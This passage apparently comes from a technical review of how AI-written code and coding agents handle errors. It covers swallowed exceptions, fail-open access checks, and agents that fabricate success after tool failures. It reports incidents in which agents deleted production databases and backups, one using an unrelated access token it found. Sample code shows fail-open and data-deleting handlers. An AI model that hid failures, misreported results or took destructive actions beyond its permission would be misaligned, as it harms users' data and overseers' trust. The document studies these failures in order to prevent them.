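Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab saw similar behaviour in whole applications. In a study published in January 2026, they built more than 15 apps with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit by describing what they wanted and leaving the code to the tool ("vibe coding"). They recorded every failure they saw, from small display faults to crashes, and sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

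Error handling is one of the nine, and the researchers list it among their three main findings. They report that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user about them, and wrote just enough error handling to keep the app from crashing.

Their example is a journal app with a button labelled "Generate AI Summary". When the request for a summary fails, the app catches the error and writes it to the developer console, a panel in the browser that most users never open. The page goes on showing "Generating…" and never changes. Code with this fault might look like this:

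```javascript
showMessage("Generating…");
try {
  showMessage(await generateSummary(entry));
} catch (error) {
  console.error(error);
}
```

This is a swallowed exception, even though the app logs it. Adding a line to the handler, such as `showMessage("Could not create a summary.")`, would fix it.

DAPLab describes another failure of the same button, which it classifies as a problem with outside services. The app needed a key, a kind of password, to get summaries from an outside service. The agent put in a placeholder instead of asking the user for a real key, so the request failed. The app then displayed a prewritten sentence beginning "Today was a good day…" as if it were the summary.

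This case is closer to Twiss's, because the agent could not have produced a working key by writing code. It could have asked for one, or disabled the button until the user supplied one. The prewritten sentence is also more misleading than the stuck page, because a user who had a pleasant day might mistake the false summary for a real one, while a page that shows "Generating…" for ten minutes looks broken.

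DAPLab reports whether each pattern appeared in each tool but not how often, so suppressed errors could be 5% of the failures or 50%. Nobody built the same apps by hand for comparison. Two of the five tools ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in tests that ended by November 2025. The researchers could record only the failures they noticed, and they probably missed some hidden ones.

Human programmers swallow errors too, as the study of catastrophic failures in distributed data systems found, and programs written by models often crash visibly. Calling traditional bugs visible and the bugs of vibe coding silent therefore overstates the difference.

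### Programs that crash instead

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, tested how well models write complete programs. They took 38 existing Python projects and wrote a short description of each. Sixteen models, the newest from late 2025, received the description and an outline of the modules the program should contain. Each model then wrote the whole program in one pass, with no chance to run and correct it.

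For each project, the researchers wrote roughly eleven tests of the program's intended behavior and four robustness tests, which supply invalid, extreme or unexpected input. They kept only tests that the original project passed. The models' average scores on the robustness tests ranged from 38% for DeepSeek-R1 to 84% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2 at 77%.

The study's example of a crash came from GPT-4o, despite its high average. Its version of Folium, a library for drawing maps, lacked defensive checks and some expected functions. The program started normally but raised exceptions during the robustness tests. Its users would at least know that it had failed, unlike users of the journal app.

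It is unclear how common such crashes were. Pan and colleagues examined 446 of the generated programs and categorized each failed case. In 17.2% of the failed cases, the program could not be built or loaded for testing. The other 82.8% failed later, but that figure combines crashes, hangs and timeouts with programs that ran and gave wrong results. One of the two causes of the Folium crash was also a missing function, which is more a sign of an unfinished program than of poor error handling.

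A high robustness score doesn't prove that a program handles errors well. If a test checks only that the program keeps running, the program can pass by ignoring bad input. GPT-4o had the best robustness score of the models tested, yet its programs passed only 27% of the functional tests.

In one experiment in this study, GPT-5.2 scored lower when it made a single round of repairs to its own work, based on tests it had generated. Its robustness score was 63.7% with the repair step and 77.2% without it, and its score for doing the job was 37.7% with the step and 41.8% without it. Pan and colleagues suggest that such tests can give an incomplete or biased picture of what needs fixing, so the repairs may break other things. The experiment covered only one model and one round of repair.

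The different working methods may explain why one study stresses hidden errors and the other found crashes. DAPLab's researchers built their apps over many rounds, and people tend to report a crash and have it fixed. Suppose a new app has five faults that cause crashes and five that hide errors. If each round of use and repair removes 80% of the crashing faults but only 10% of the hidden ones, two rounds leave an average of 0.2 crashing faults and about 4 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from half to 95%. If the agent also hides some crashes behind a broad catch instead of fixing them, the number of hidden faults will fall more slowly or even rise.

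A finished app can contain many silent failures even if the model had no initial preference for them. To measure that preference, researchers would need to examine the first version of the code as well as the last.

### How agents report failed tools

Coding agents also report to their users, for example that a task is finished or that the tests pass. If models hide failures in these reports too, the swallowed exceptions in their code could be part of a wider tendency. Two experiments from 2026 examined what agents report after a tool fails, though mostly on tasks other than programming.

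In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a user's request and the record of a tool failure, such as a browser timeout or a missing attachment. The models only had to write the reply, not choose a tool or decide whether to try again. Human graders checked whether the reply claimed a success that the record did not support.

Without special instructions, 22.8% of the replies contained such a false claim. The rate depended heavily on the type of request. The first three models tested (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3) made almost no false claims when the request was neutral or urgent, or when the user expected a particular answer. They made false claims in 85% of replies when the request forced them to choose an answer. Such requests made up a fifth of the tasks but accounted for about 60% of these models' false claims. Most of the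 rest came from requests that pressed the model to conceal the failure.

Twiss's request for completed code without commentary was somewhat like a forced choice, because it left little room to say that the task couldn't be done. GPT-5 might have done better with a neutral request. But Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for each type of request, so they can't say how much of the difference came from the wording.

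Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest false-claim rate, at 6%, and Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer and larger model, had the highest, at 34%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell to 3% when it was instructed to disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims. It could evidently recognise most of the failures, but it often claimed success when the user pushed for an answer.

In that experiment the failure was always visible. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) also tested failures that produce no error message. The researchers gave agents 30 multi-step tasks, using real files and databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail at a set point. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4 and two older Llama models. They compared each final answer with the true one and classed it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer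 stated as fact) or an honest failure.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| All nine fault types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

When the system denied permission, the agents usually said they could not get the data. When a tool returned only part of the data, they often used it as if it were complete. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because this fault left the tool's output unchanged in more than a quarter of the runs where it occurred.

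To check whether the tasks most affected by partial data were harder to begin with, Kaynar and colleagues also made the same tool fail at the same point in the same task, varying only what it returned. Models fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

"Fabricated" is a harsh word for the sales total, because the agent correctly added the rows it received and had no error message to conceal. A person given the same half of the file might have made that mistake too. Two further results suggest that agents often fail to notice when data is incomplete. Telling them to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6%, but fabrication after partial data was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. When the researchers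 stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

### From reports back to code

These experiments are only indirect evidence about error handling in code, because they graded what agents told the user, not programs written for others to run later. An agent whose tool fails can see the error message, but a model writing a handler usually has to anticipate the failure and decide what a future user will need to know. A model might report every failed tool honestly and still write `return 0` in a handler because it has seen that pattern in so much existing code.

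A direct test would have a model use a tool that fails, then write a function that calls the same tool. Researchers would trigger the failure again and check whether the function reports it. If models that reported the failure honestly also wrote functions that reported it, studies of agents would be better evidence of how models handle errors in the code they write.

Error handling in code can also affect what an agent reports, because agents often get their information from other programs. If a program catches an exception halfway through a file and returns the rows it has read so far, the agent receives the kind of partial data that led to the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. If the program raised the exception instead, the agent would usually report it.

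*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes this risk in one working agent system. A backup AI service replied that it had used up its free quota. One program wrapped that reply in a general server error, the next did not read the details, and a third reduced what was left to an error code and a short phrase. The paper warns that the last recipient of such a message is often another model, which may invent an explanation for the failure.

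The same system ran automatic checks on its own condition. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but the code for 67 checks was in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program found an empty string, ran it without error and recorded a pass. This continued for months, until a new check was tested by deliberately creating the fault it was meant to catch, and it still passed. Twiss's two-line program also used a name that did not exist, but pandas stopped it on the first run.

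## Security checks that allow access when they fail

The health checks that recorded a pass without testing anything hid faults from the system's operators, but a security check with the same flaw lets in people it should keep out. Scans of public code have found many broad exception handlers in AI-written files, but they rarely show what the surrounding code protected, and Parris states that his scanner does not detect security vulnerabilities. Evidence on fail-open checks must come from other sources, and there is little of it.

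### How a timeout becomes permission

Suppose a clinic's web app asks a separate permission service whether a user may open a patient's record. One morning the service slows down and doesn't answer within two seconds. The call raises a timeout exception, which this function catches:

```python
def can_open(user, record):
    try:
        return permissions.lookup(user, record, timeout=2)
    except Exception:
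        return True
```

The function returns `True`, so the app displays the record. The author may have wanted to keep doctors working through an outage, but while the service is down, every signed-in user can open every record. Because the catch is broad, misspelling `lookup` in a later edit would have the same effect even when the service is working, and a test that signs in as a permitted user would still pass.

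A rate limiter can fail open even if no line of its code explicitly grants access. It counts each user's recent requests, often in a shared data store such as Redis, and refuses any above a limit. If Redis times out and a broad exception handler returns 0 as the count, every user appears to be under the limit. On a sign-in page that allows five guesses a minute, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes more than 33 hours. Without the limit, an attacker who makes 100 guesses a second can try them all in less than two minutes.

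Signature checks can also fail open. When a customer pays, a payment company might send the shop a signed message, and the shop verifies the signature with a key it downloads from the company. If the download times out, a broad exception handler might log a warning and let the program process the message anyway. Until the download works again, anyone who can send a message to the address where the shop receives these notices can mark an order as paid.

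### What it costs to refuse

A fail-closed version of the clinic's function looks like this:

```python
def can_open(user, record):
    try:
        return permissions.lookup(user, record, timeout=2)
    except TimeoutError as error:
        raise AccessUnavailable("Cannot check permissions") from error
```

When `AccessUnavailable` is raised, the app shows the user a "try again" page. The handler catches only timeouts, so it doesn't catch the exception raised by a misspelt name. The record then stays inaccessible unless a caller catches and ignores that exception.

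With a fail-closed check, the app stops showing records whenever the permission service stops answering. If the service is down 0.1% of the time, that is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 10,000 requests an hour, the outage affects 7,200 requests. If a working check would have refused 1% of them, the fail-open version wrongly opens 72 records, while the fail-closed version wrongly blocks 7,128 requests. Failing closed does less harm overall if one wrongly opened record is more than 99 times as harmful as one wrongly blocked request.

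That calculation assumes outages happen by chance. An attacker who can overload the permission service can choose when it fails and then request the records they want, much like the attacker who overfills a network switch's address table. Far more than 1% of requests could then deserve refusal. But blocking a request in a clinic could delay urgent treatment. The clinic could add an emergency override that records who used it, which would expose far less than opening every record to everyone.

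Refusing the payment message does much less harm. The shop can reply with an error, and if the payment company sends the message again later, the order is marked as paid a few minutes late. The right choice for a rate limiter depends on what it protects. If it only keeps a product search from getting slow, letting requests through during a short Redis outage may be sensible. On a sign-in page, letting them through would remove the protection against password guessing.

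### The fault in security catalogues

MITRE places CWE-636, its entry for failing open, under the broader weaknesses of improper handling of exceptional conditions and violation of secure design principles. OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes CWE-636 in category A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", of its 2025 Top 10, a widely used list of the main risks in web applications. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) summarises A10 as unsafe error paths that "can leak information, bypass checks, or fail open".

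The idea behind the category dates back to at least 2004, when OWASP's list included "Improper Error Handling", under which MITRE also records CWE-636. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) nevertheless calls the category brand-new.

A10 is too broad to show whether a program fails open or closed. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses, including catching generic exceptions, detecting an error without acting on it, uncaught exceptions and division by zero. A program that crashes on an error and one that ignores it can therefore both have A10 faults. Researchers who found many A10 faults in AI-written code would still need to separate these two kinds before drawing conclusions about failing open.

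CWE-636 is more specific, but counts based on it are unreliable. GCVE's *CWE-636 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 129 vulnerabilities by late August 2026. At least one of these is a withdrawn duplicate, and some fail-open flaws are listed under other headings. MITRE noted in 2008 that design faults of this kind rarely become public because they are hard to fix.

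### Fail-open flaws in OpenClaw

Some recent examples come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to Fortune (2026), its creator, Peter Steinberger, said of the prototype that he "just prompted it into existence". According to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, he shipped the project essentially alone with AI agents.

OpenClaw scans plugins for security problems before installing them. According to VulnCheck's security advisory *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31*, a failed scan did not block installation in versions before 2026.3.31, though the user saw a warning and had to choose to proceed. VulnCheck classed the flaw as CWE-636 and rated it medium severity. The program failed open but, unlike the clinic's function, disclosed the failure.

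Another OpenClaw flaw needed no timeout or exception. CIRCL's *CWE-863 Incorrect Authorization* records that a plugin for the chat program Synology Chat could restrict access to a list of allowed users, but let any Synology user through if the list was empty. A line like this one would have that effect:

```python
if allowed_ids and user_id not in allowed_ids:
    refuse()
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the program skips the refusal. Anyone who turned on the restriction before adding any names would have had no protection. The record lists this flaw under incorrect authorization, so a search for CWE-636 alone could miss it.

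*Dangerous by Default*, a review of OpenClaw's security record, also mentions fail-open addresses for incoming messages and missing signature checks. These are real examples of the faults described above in a project that AI largely wrote, but they don't show that AI made the faults more likely. The advisories don't identify who or what wrote the faulty lines, and researchers have examined OpenClaw closely, which tends to uncover more flaws. Nobody has compared it with a similar project written by people.

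### Vulnerabilities in code that passes its tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied "silent failures" in code written by agents. They use the term for security holes in code that parses correctly and passes the available functional tests. This is different from silent recovery, because the program may never encounter an error.

One study tested seven agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan, write and revise code, on 150 Python tasks. In 85 tasks, the frameworks had to write a secure version of insecure code. The other 65 involved known vulnerabilities from real projects. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The frameworks produced 1,030 usable results.

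Bai and colleagues then looked for security holes in the results that had passed the functional tests. They used Bandit, which scans Python code for security problems, and a score that rises when user input and a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, occur in the same code. Together they flagged 252 results, and manual review confirmed 170. In 39 of those, the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it.

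| Category | Cases | What the agent did | When the hole is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | Left out a protection or kept a dangerous operation | Usually all the time |
| Introduction | 52 | Added a hole that the original code did not have | Usually all the time, though some may depend on an error |
| Inadequacy | 36 | Added a defence that an attacker can get around | Whenever an attacker sends suitable input |

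In one omission, an agent was asked to repair code that built a system command from user input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command, so an attacker could exploit the code while every service it used was working normally. The inadequate defences can also be exploited without a service failing. One agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing file paths as plain text, which an attacker can get around with a path written to pass the comparison.

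A few of the other cases could involve behaviour under error. In ten introductions, the agent wrote a secret such as a signing key directly into the code. Sometimes programmers do this with a fallback value:

```python
key = os.environ.get("SIGNING_KEY", "dev-key")
```

If `SIGNING_KEY` is not set, the program uses `dev-key`, and anyone who can read the code can use that key to forge a signature. The check fails open only when the setting is missing, whereas it would be insecure on every run if the agent had written `key = "dev-key"`. Bai and colleagues count both as hardcoded secrets. Four omissions kept an unsafe setting. Some of these settings were debug flags, which in many web frameworks reveal internal details when an error occurs. Such a leak would fall under A10, but it would not grant anyone access by itself.

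Bai and colleagues divide the 170 cases into ten detailed types, none of which is defined by what the code does after a failure. Their methods would also probably miss the clinic's function, because it works in tests where the permission service answers, and the score would not recognise returning `True` as a dangerous operation. The study shows that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security, but it does not estimate how often agents write fail-open checks. It also can't give a general rate of security holes, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular patterns.

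### Access rules with no refusal

Models also write access rules in specialised languages such as Rego. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote Rego rules from a single prompt. For policies that were supposed to deny an action, 62.5% of the results had incorrect denial rules. A typical result contained `default allow := false` but no rule that explicitly denied the action.

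That line is fail-closed if the program checks only whether the policy allows the action. But some programs check whether the policy *denies* it. If the policy has no denial rule, the result is "undefined", and a program that treats "undefined" as "not denied" grants access. A handler that returns `False` in both `is_allowed` and `is_blocked` has the same problem, because `False` from `is_blocked` lets the action through.

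The 62.5% is the rate of faulty rules, and the share that would let somebody in depends on the programs that use them. Other errors in the study opened access more directly. In 60% of policies meant to apply only to an item's owner, the model left out the ownership condition, so access would be open even when nothing failed.

### Evidence that AI-written checks deny access

The developers of Breeze, a platform for managing other organisations' computers, report the opposite experience. In *What AI Gets Right (and Wrong) About Security Engineering*, an article on the project's blog, Hebebrand writes that AI generated nearly all of Breeze's 273,000 lines of code and that every safety-critical check denies access on error. If the Redis store behind the rate limiter is unreachable, Breeze blocks requests. If it can't confirm that a customer has budget left for the built-in AI assistant, it rejects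 the request. The assistant also can't use a tool if Breeze can't determine which permission level the tool requires.

Breeze is useful evidence that models can write fail-closed checks consistently across a large program. It is weaker evidence of what they write by default, because Hebebrand says the AI implements the pattern "as specified". The developers may have asked for checks that deny on error, in which case the model was following instructions. However, he also says the AI added more layers of rate limiting than anyone asked for, so some of its caution may have been unprompted.

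Breeze is a single project, described by its makers. Hebebrand does not report that the team switched off Redis or the budget service to confirm the behaviour. He claims that human developers often write fail-open checks under deadline pressure, but gives no figures. The same article describes a silent fault elsewhere in Breeze, where the browser sent the size of a terminal window before the server was ready, so the setting never took effect.

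Broader evidence also suggests that agents often try to improve security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among 33,596 that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. In these, the agents mostly strengthened existing protections, and they often improved error handling. But improved error handling could mean refusing access after a timeout or writing a clearer log message, so the finding is weak evidence of whether the checks fail open or closed.

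### The missing experiment

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have disabled a service that AI-written access checks depend on and recorded whether the checks then allowed or denied access. A related study, *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), tested 2,735 AI-written repairs to faulty access checks that had applied and built successfully, to see whether a known attack still worked and whether the application still did its job. An access check could pass both tests and still let everyone in during an outage.

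*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) used the closest method but did not test access. The researchers had ten models write 9,100 solutions to 24 everyday programming tasks, such as refunding an order. They interrupted each working solution just before it changed a database, wrote a file or sent an email, then ran it again to check for damaged data and repeated actions, such as a second refund.

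Mahmud and colleagues' main finding was that code can be safe only because of the environment it runs in. By default, Python's SQLite database library groups changes into a transaction, which discards unfinished changes after a crash. When the researchers repeated their tests in a mode that saves each change immediately, 54% of the database code that had never left data half-updated in the default mode did so. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

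The safety of an access check also depends on the code that calls it, since a caller with a broad catch can ignore the exception that a fail-closed check raises. A good experiment would therefore test each check with more than one caller. It would first confirm that the check admits permitted users and refuses others, then make the permission service time out, return an empty reply or return a malformed one, and record whether the app displayed the protected record. It would also compare prompts that ask for fail-closed behaviour with prompts that do not. Mahmud and colleagues found that strong models could repair nearly all of their unsafe database code but often wrote safe code only when asked. The Breeze account does not show whether the same is true of access checks.

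Developers can run a smaller version of this test on their own code. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises writing tests for sign-in and access rules by hand, and adding cases that the AI did not generate, such as expired sign-in tokens and malformed data. For the clinic, developers could expose the fault with one more test, in which they sign in as a user who is not allowed to see a record, stop the permission service, and try to open the record.

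## Deleting and rebuilding data or systems after an error

Deleting data to recover from an error can destroy records permanently, whereas a permission check that fails open exposes records but leaves them in place. A code model can write an error handler that deletes data, or a coding agent can run a deletion command itself during a task.

Most of the evidence concerns agents. An agent's command usually runs once, and someone who can stop it may be watching. An error-handling branch in a program may go unused for months, then run on a machine its author never sees, and run again for every user who hits the same error.

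### Programs that delete data to clear an error

A database's schema is the description of its tables and columns. When a programmer adds a column to the code, an existing database no longer matches it, and the program may fail. This function makes the error go away:

```python
def open_database(path):
    db = connect(path)
    if db.schema_version != EXPECTED_VERSION:
        db.drop_all_tables()
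        db.create_all_tables()
    return db
```

On a developer's laptop, the tables are empty or hold a few sample rows that a script can restore. Dropping them saves the developer from writing a migration, which is a script that changes the tables while keeping their contents. In production, where customers use the program, each release that changes the schema would empty the database on its first start.

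In the earlier comparison, the damage D is close to zero for an empty database, so deleting it is better than stopping to investigate for almost any values of the other numbers. In production, D is the loss of everything added since the last working backup. A hypothetical shop that takes 300 orders a day and backs up once a week would lose about 1,050 orders on average.

People have built this kind of recovery into their tools. Prisma, which makes software that connects programs to databases, intended its command `prisma migrate reset` for development. The command wipes a database. Madden (2026) wrote on the company's blog, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, that older versions suggested running it whenever the database reached a state Prisma could not manage. People followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents did the same. Madden was promoting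 a new version without the command, but he was also admitting a fault in his company's product.

The same thing can happen to a settings file:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    try:
        return read_json(path)
    except Exception:
        write_json(path, DEFAULTS)
        return DEFAULTS
```

The `write_json` line replaces the user's settings with the defaults. Without it, this would be ordinary silent recovery, and the program would ignore the settings until somebody repaired the file. During development, overwriting the file usually changes nothing because it already contains the defaults. A customer's file may hold years of adjustments, and a single missing comma, which a person could fix in seconds, can make it unreadable to the program and cause it to be overwritten.

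The broad catch makes the function more dangerous because it also catches temporary faults. If another program is halfway through saving the file, `load_settings` reads half of it, fails, and replaces the whole file with defaults. The function could instead rename the damaged file, write a new one, and tell the user, which would get the program running without losing anything.

Clearing a cache can destroy data, because programs sometimes keep the only copy there, although they can normally fetch cached data again. A note-taking app, for example, might store new notes in its cache until the phone has a connection. If a customer writes notes for a week without a signal and one entry becomes damaged, clearing the cache deletes the whole week's notes, and the server has no copy of them. The developer might not notice this problem because their own phone is always online, so the server has every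 note and the app can download them again in a few seconds.

The main studies of AI-written error handling report no figures for any of these patterns. Parris's scanner and the large study of commits by Liu and colleagues both look for broad catches, so they would probably flag `load_settings`, but they would not distinguish it from a handler that returns 0 and leaves the file alone. They could miss `open_database` because it has no handler. The agent studies discussed below count deletions that agents carried out, not the share of generated programs that contain a destructive branch.

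Researchers could measure how often generated programs delete data after an error by running them with a database that contains records but has an outdated schema, a settings file with a missing comma, and a cache of unsent notes. They would then check what was left after each program started. An empty test database would not reveal the deletion of records.

### Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported on an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use to examine their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours.

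Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It called the event extremely limited. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

The two accounts are compatible. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Misconfigured permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so instead of making a smaller repair, which Amazon's reply does not address.

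AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder, in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, thought this fit poorly with the claim of simple user error. But requiring a second reviewer also makes sense when an engineer has too much access, so the change doesn't show who was right.

The deletion was probably a response to a fault in the environment, but nobody has publicly said what the fault was or whether a smaller repair would have worked. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it "came across an issue". A senior AWS employee, referring to this outage and an earlier one that involved another Amazon tool, told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention".

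### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses. In February 2026 he was using the agent Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He described what went wrong in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description and records what it has created in a "state file".

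Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of his existing systems, so when the agent ran Terraform, it began to create them all again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it.

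The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then wrote that it could not finish the cleanup with the AWS commands it had been using, and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let the command run. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

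AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested. The agent had also advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That is partly right, but the mistake alone had only produced duplicates.

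### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Its login details did not match what the system expected. Founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided on its own to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

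To do so, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the production database and the backups on the same volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

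When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model's account of its own reasons, written afterward in reply to an angry question, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the backups on the volume had only looked unavailable to the customer. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The request the agent used had no such delay, so Railway added one. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but according to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, though the website did not make the choice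 obvious.

### Which deletions were responses to an error

| Incident | What came before the deletion | What the agent deleted | Response to an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | An issue that nobody has described publicly | The environment of a cost-reporting service | Probably |
| DataTalks.Club | An instruction to remove duplicates | The course platform, its database and its automatic backups | Only in part |
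| PocketOS | A credential mismatch | The volume with the production database | Yes |

PocketOS is the clearest case of destructive recovery. The agent tried to clear an error by deleting a volume. That would have been a questionable repair even if the volume had held only test data, though it would have done little harm. The result was disastrous because the agent was also mistaken about which data it was deleting.

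At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev asked the agent to delete duplicates, and it deleted the wrong things. If the state file had listed only the duplicates, `terraform destroy` would have done what he wanted. The agent switched to this broader command when narrower ones stopped working, so an error did influence its choice. But the database had not caused any error, and the agent was not trying to repair it.

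In another case, the error message showed the agent a destructive way to proceed. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change one field in a schema and dropped 87 tables, because its settings file pointed to the production database. When a database tool refuses to run a risky command without a person present, its error text often includes the option that overrides the refusal, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed can add that option.

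### Counting failures from users' reports

Four incidents give little evidence of how common such deletions are. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues, which are users' public reports of problems, from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models filtered these down to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work.

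Destructive operations were involved in 134 of the 547 failures (24.5%). Al Hasan and Biswas define these as commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorisation. They were the second most common kind of failure, after ignoring an explicit instruction. One report could have several labels. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long debugging session, destroying 23 days of work. None of the 185 research papers they also reviewed covered this kind of failure.

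The label describes only the result, so the 134 cases can include both deletions meant to clear an error and deletions caused by a misread request. More than 65% of all 547 failures arose while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. In those tasks something often isn't working yet, so agents have many chances to try deleting and rebuilding. They may also be the tasks that people most often give to agents.

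These 134 reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from or what share of deletions users reported. Two hypothetical cases give very different rates. If users reported 1 in 100 destructive operations across 10 million sessions, there would have been 13,400 such operations, or about one per 750 sessions. If users reported one in five across a billion sessions, there would have been 670, or about one per 1.5 million sessions.

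The 24.5% has a similar problem, because users are far more likely to notice and report some failures than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found only 13 cases of "evasive repair", in which an agent hides a warning, error or failing test instead of fixing the fault. They found ten times as many destructive operations. But users notice a missing database within minutes and may never notice a swallowed exception, so the ratio depends more on what they notice than on what agents do.

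### What decides the damage in a database

An experiment can supply the missing denominator for a failure rate, at least for its own tasks. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked whether the damage depends mainly on the model, its permissions, or the database software. They set up the same invented shop's data in each database system, with production and staging copies, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. After each trial they compared the data with the original and tried whatever undo the system offered. They counted a loss as permanent only if protected records were still missing or altered after that.

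In one part of the study, the researchers used scripts, not AI, to make 22 typical mistakes in PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL caused permanent loss, as did 18 of 21 on MySQL and MariaDB and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend, none caused permanent loss. This confirms that the recommended backups work, but the test was easy because the researchers took each backup just before the mistake and no customer had added data in between.

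The other main part ran AI agents on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. The agents received ordinary requests, such as freeing disk space or cleaning up staging, that contained a trap. Each figure in the table comes from about 432 trials with four small models. The default account usually had full privileges, while the restricted account could change individual records but usually could not delete whole tables.

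| Database system | Any protected record lost: default account | Any protected record lost: restricted account | Original records lost: default account | Original records lost: restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
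| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

Agents using Cassandra destroyed protected records in 14.4% of trials with the default account, about as often as on PostgreSQL. But Cassandra automatically saves a copy before anyone empties or drops a table, and restoring those copies reversed every loss. `open_database` would do far less lasting harm on Cassandra than on PostgreSQL if somebody noticed the loss and knew how to restore the copy.

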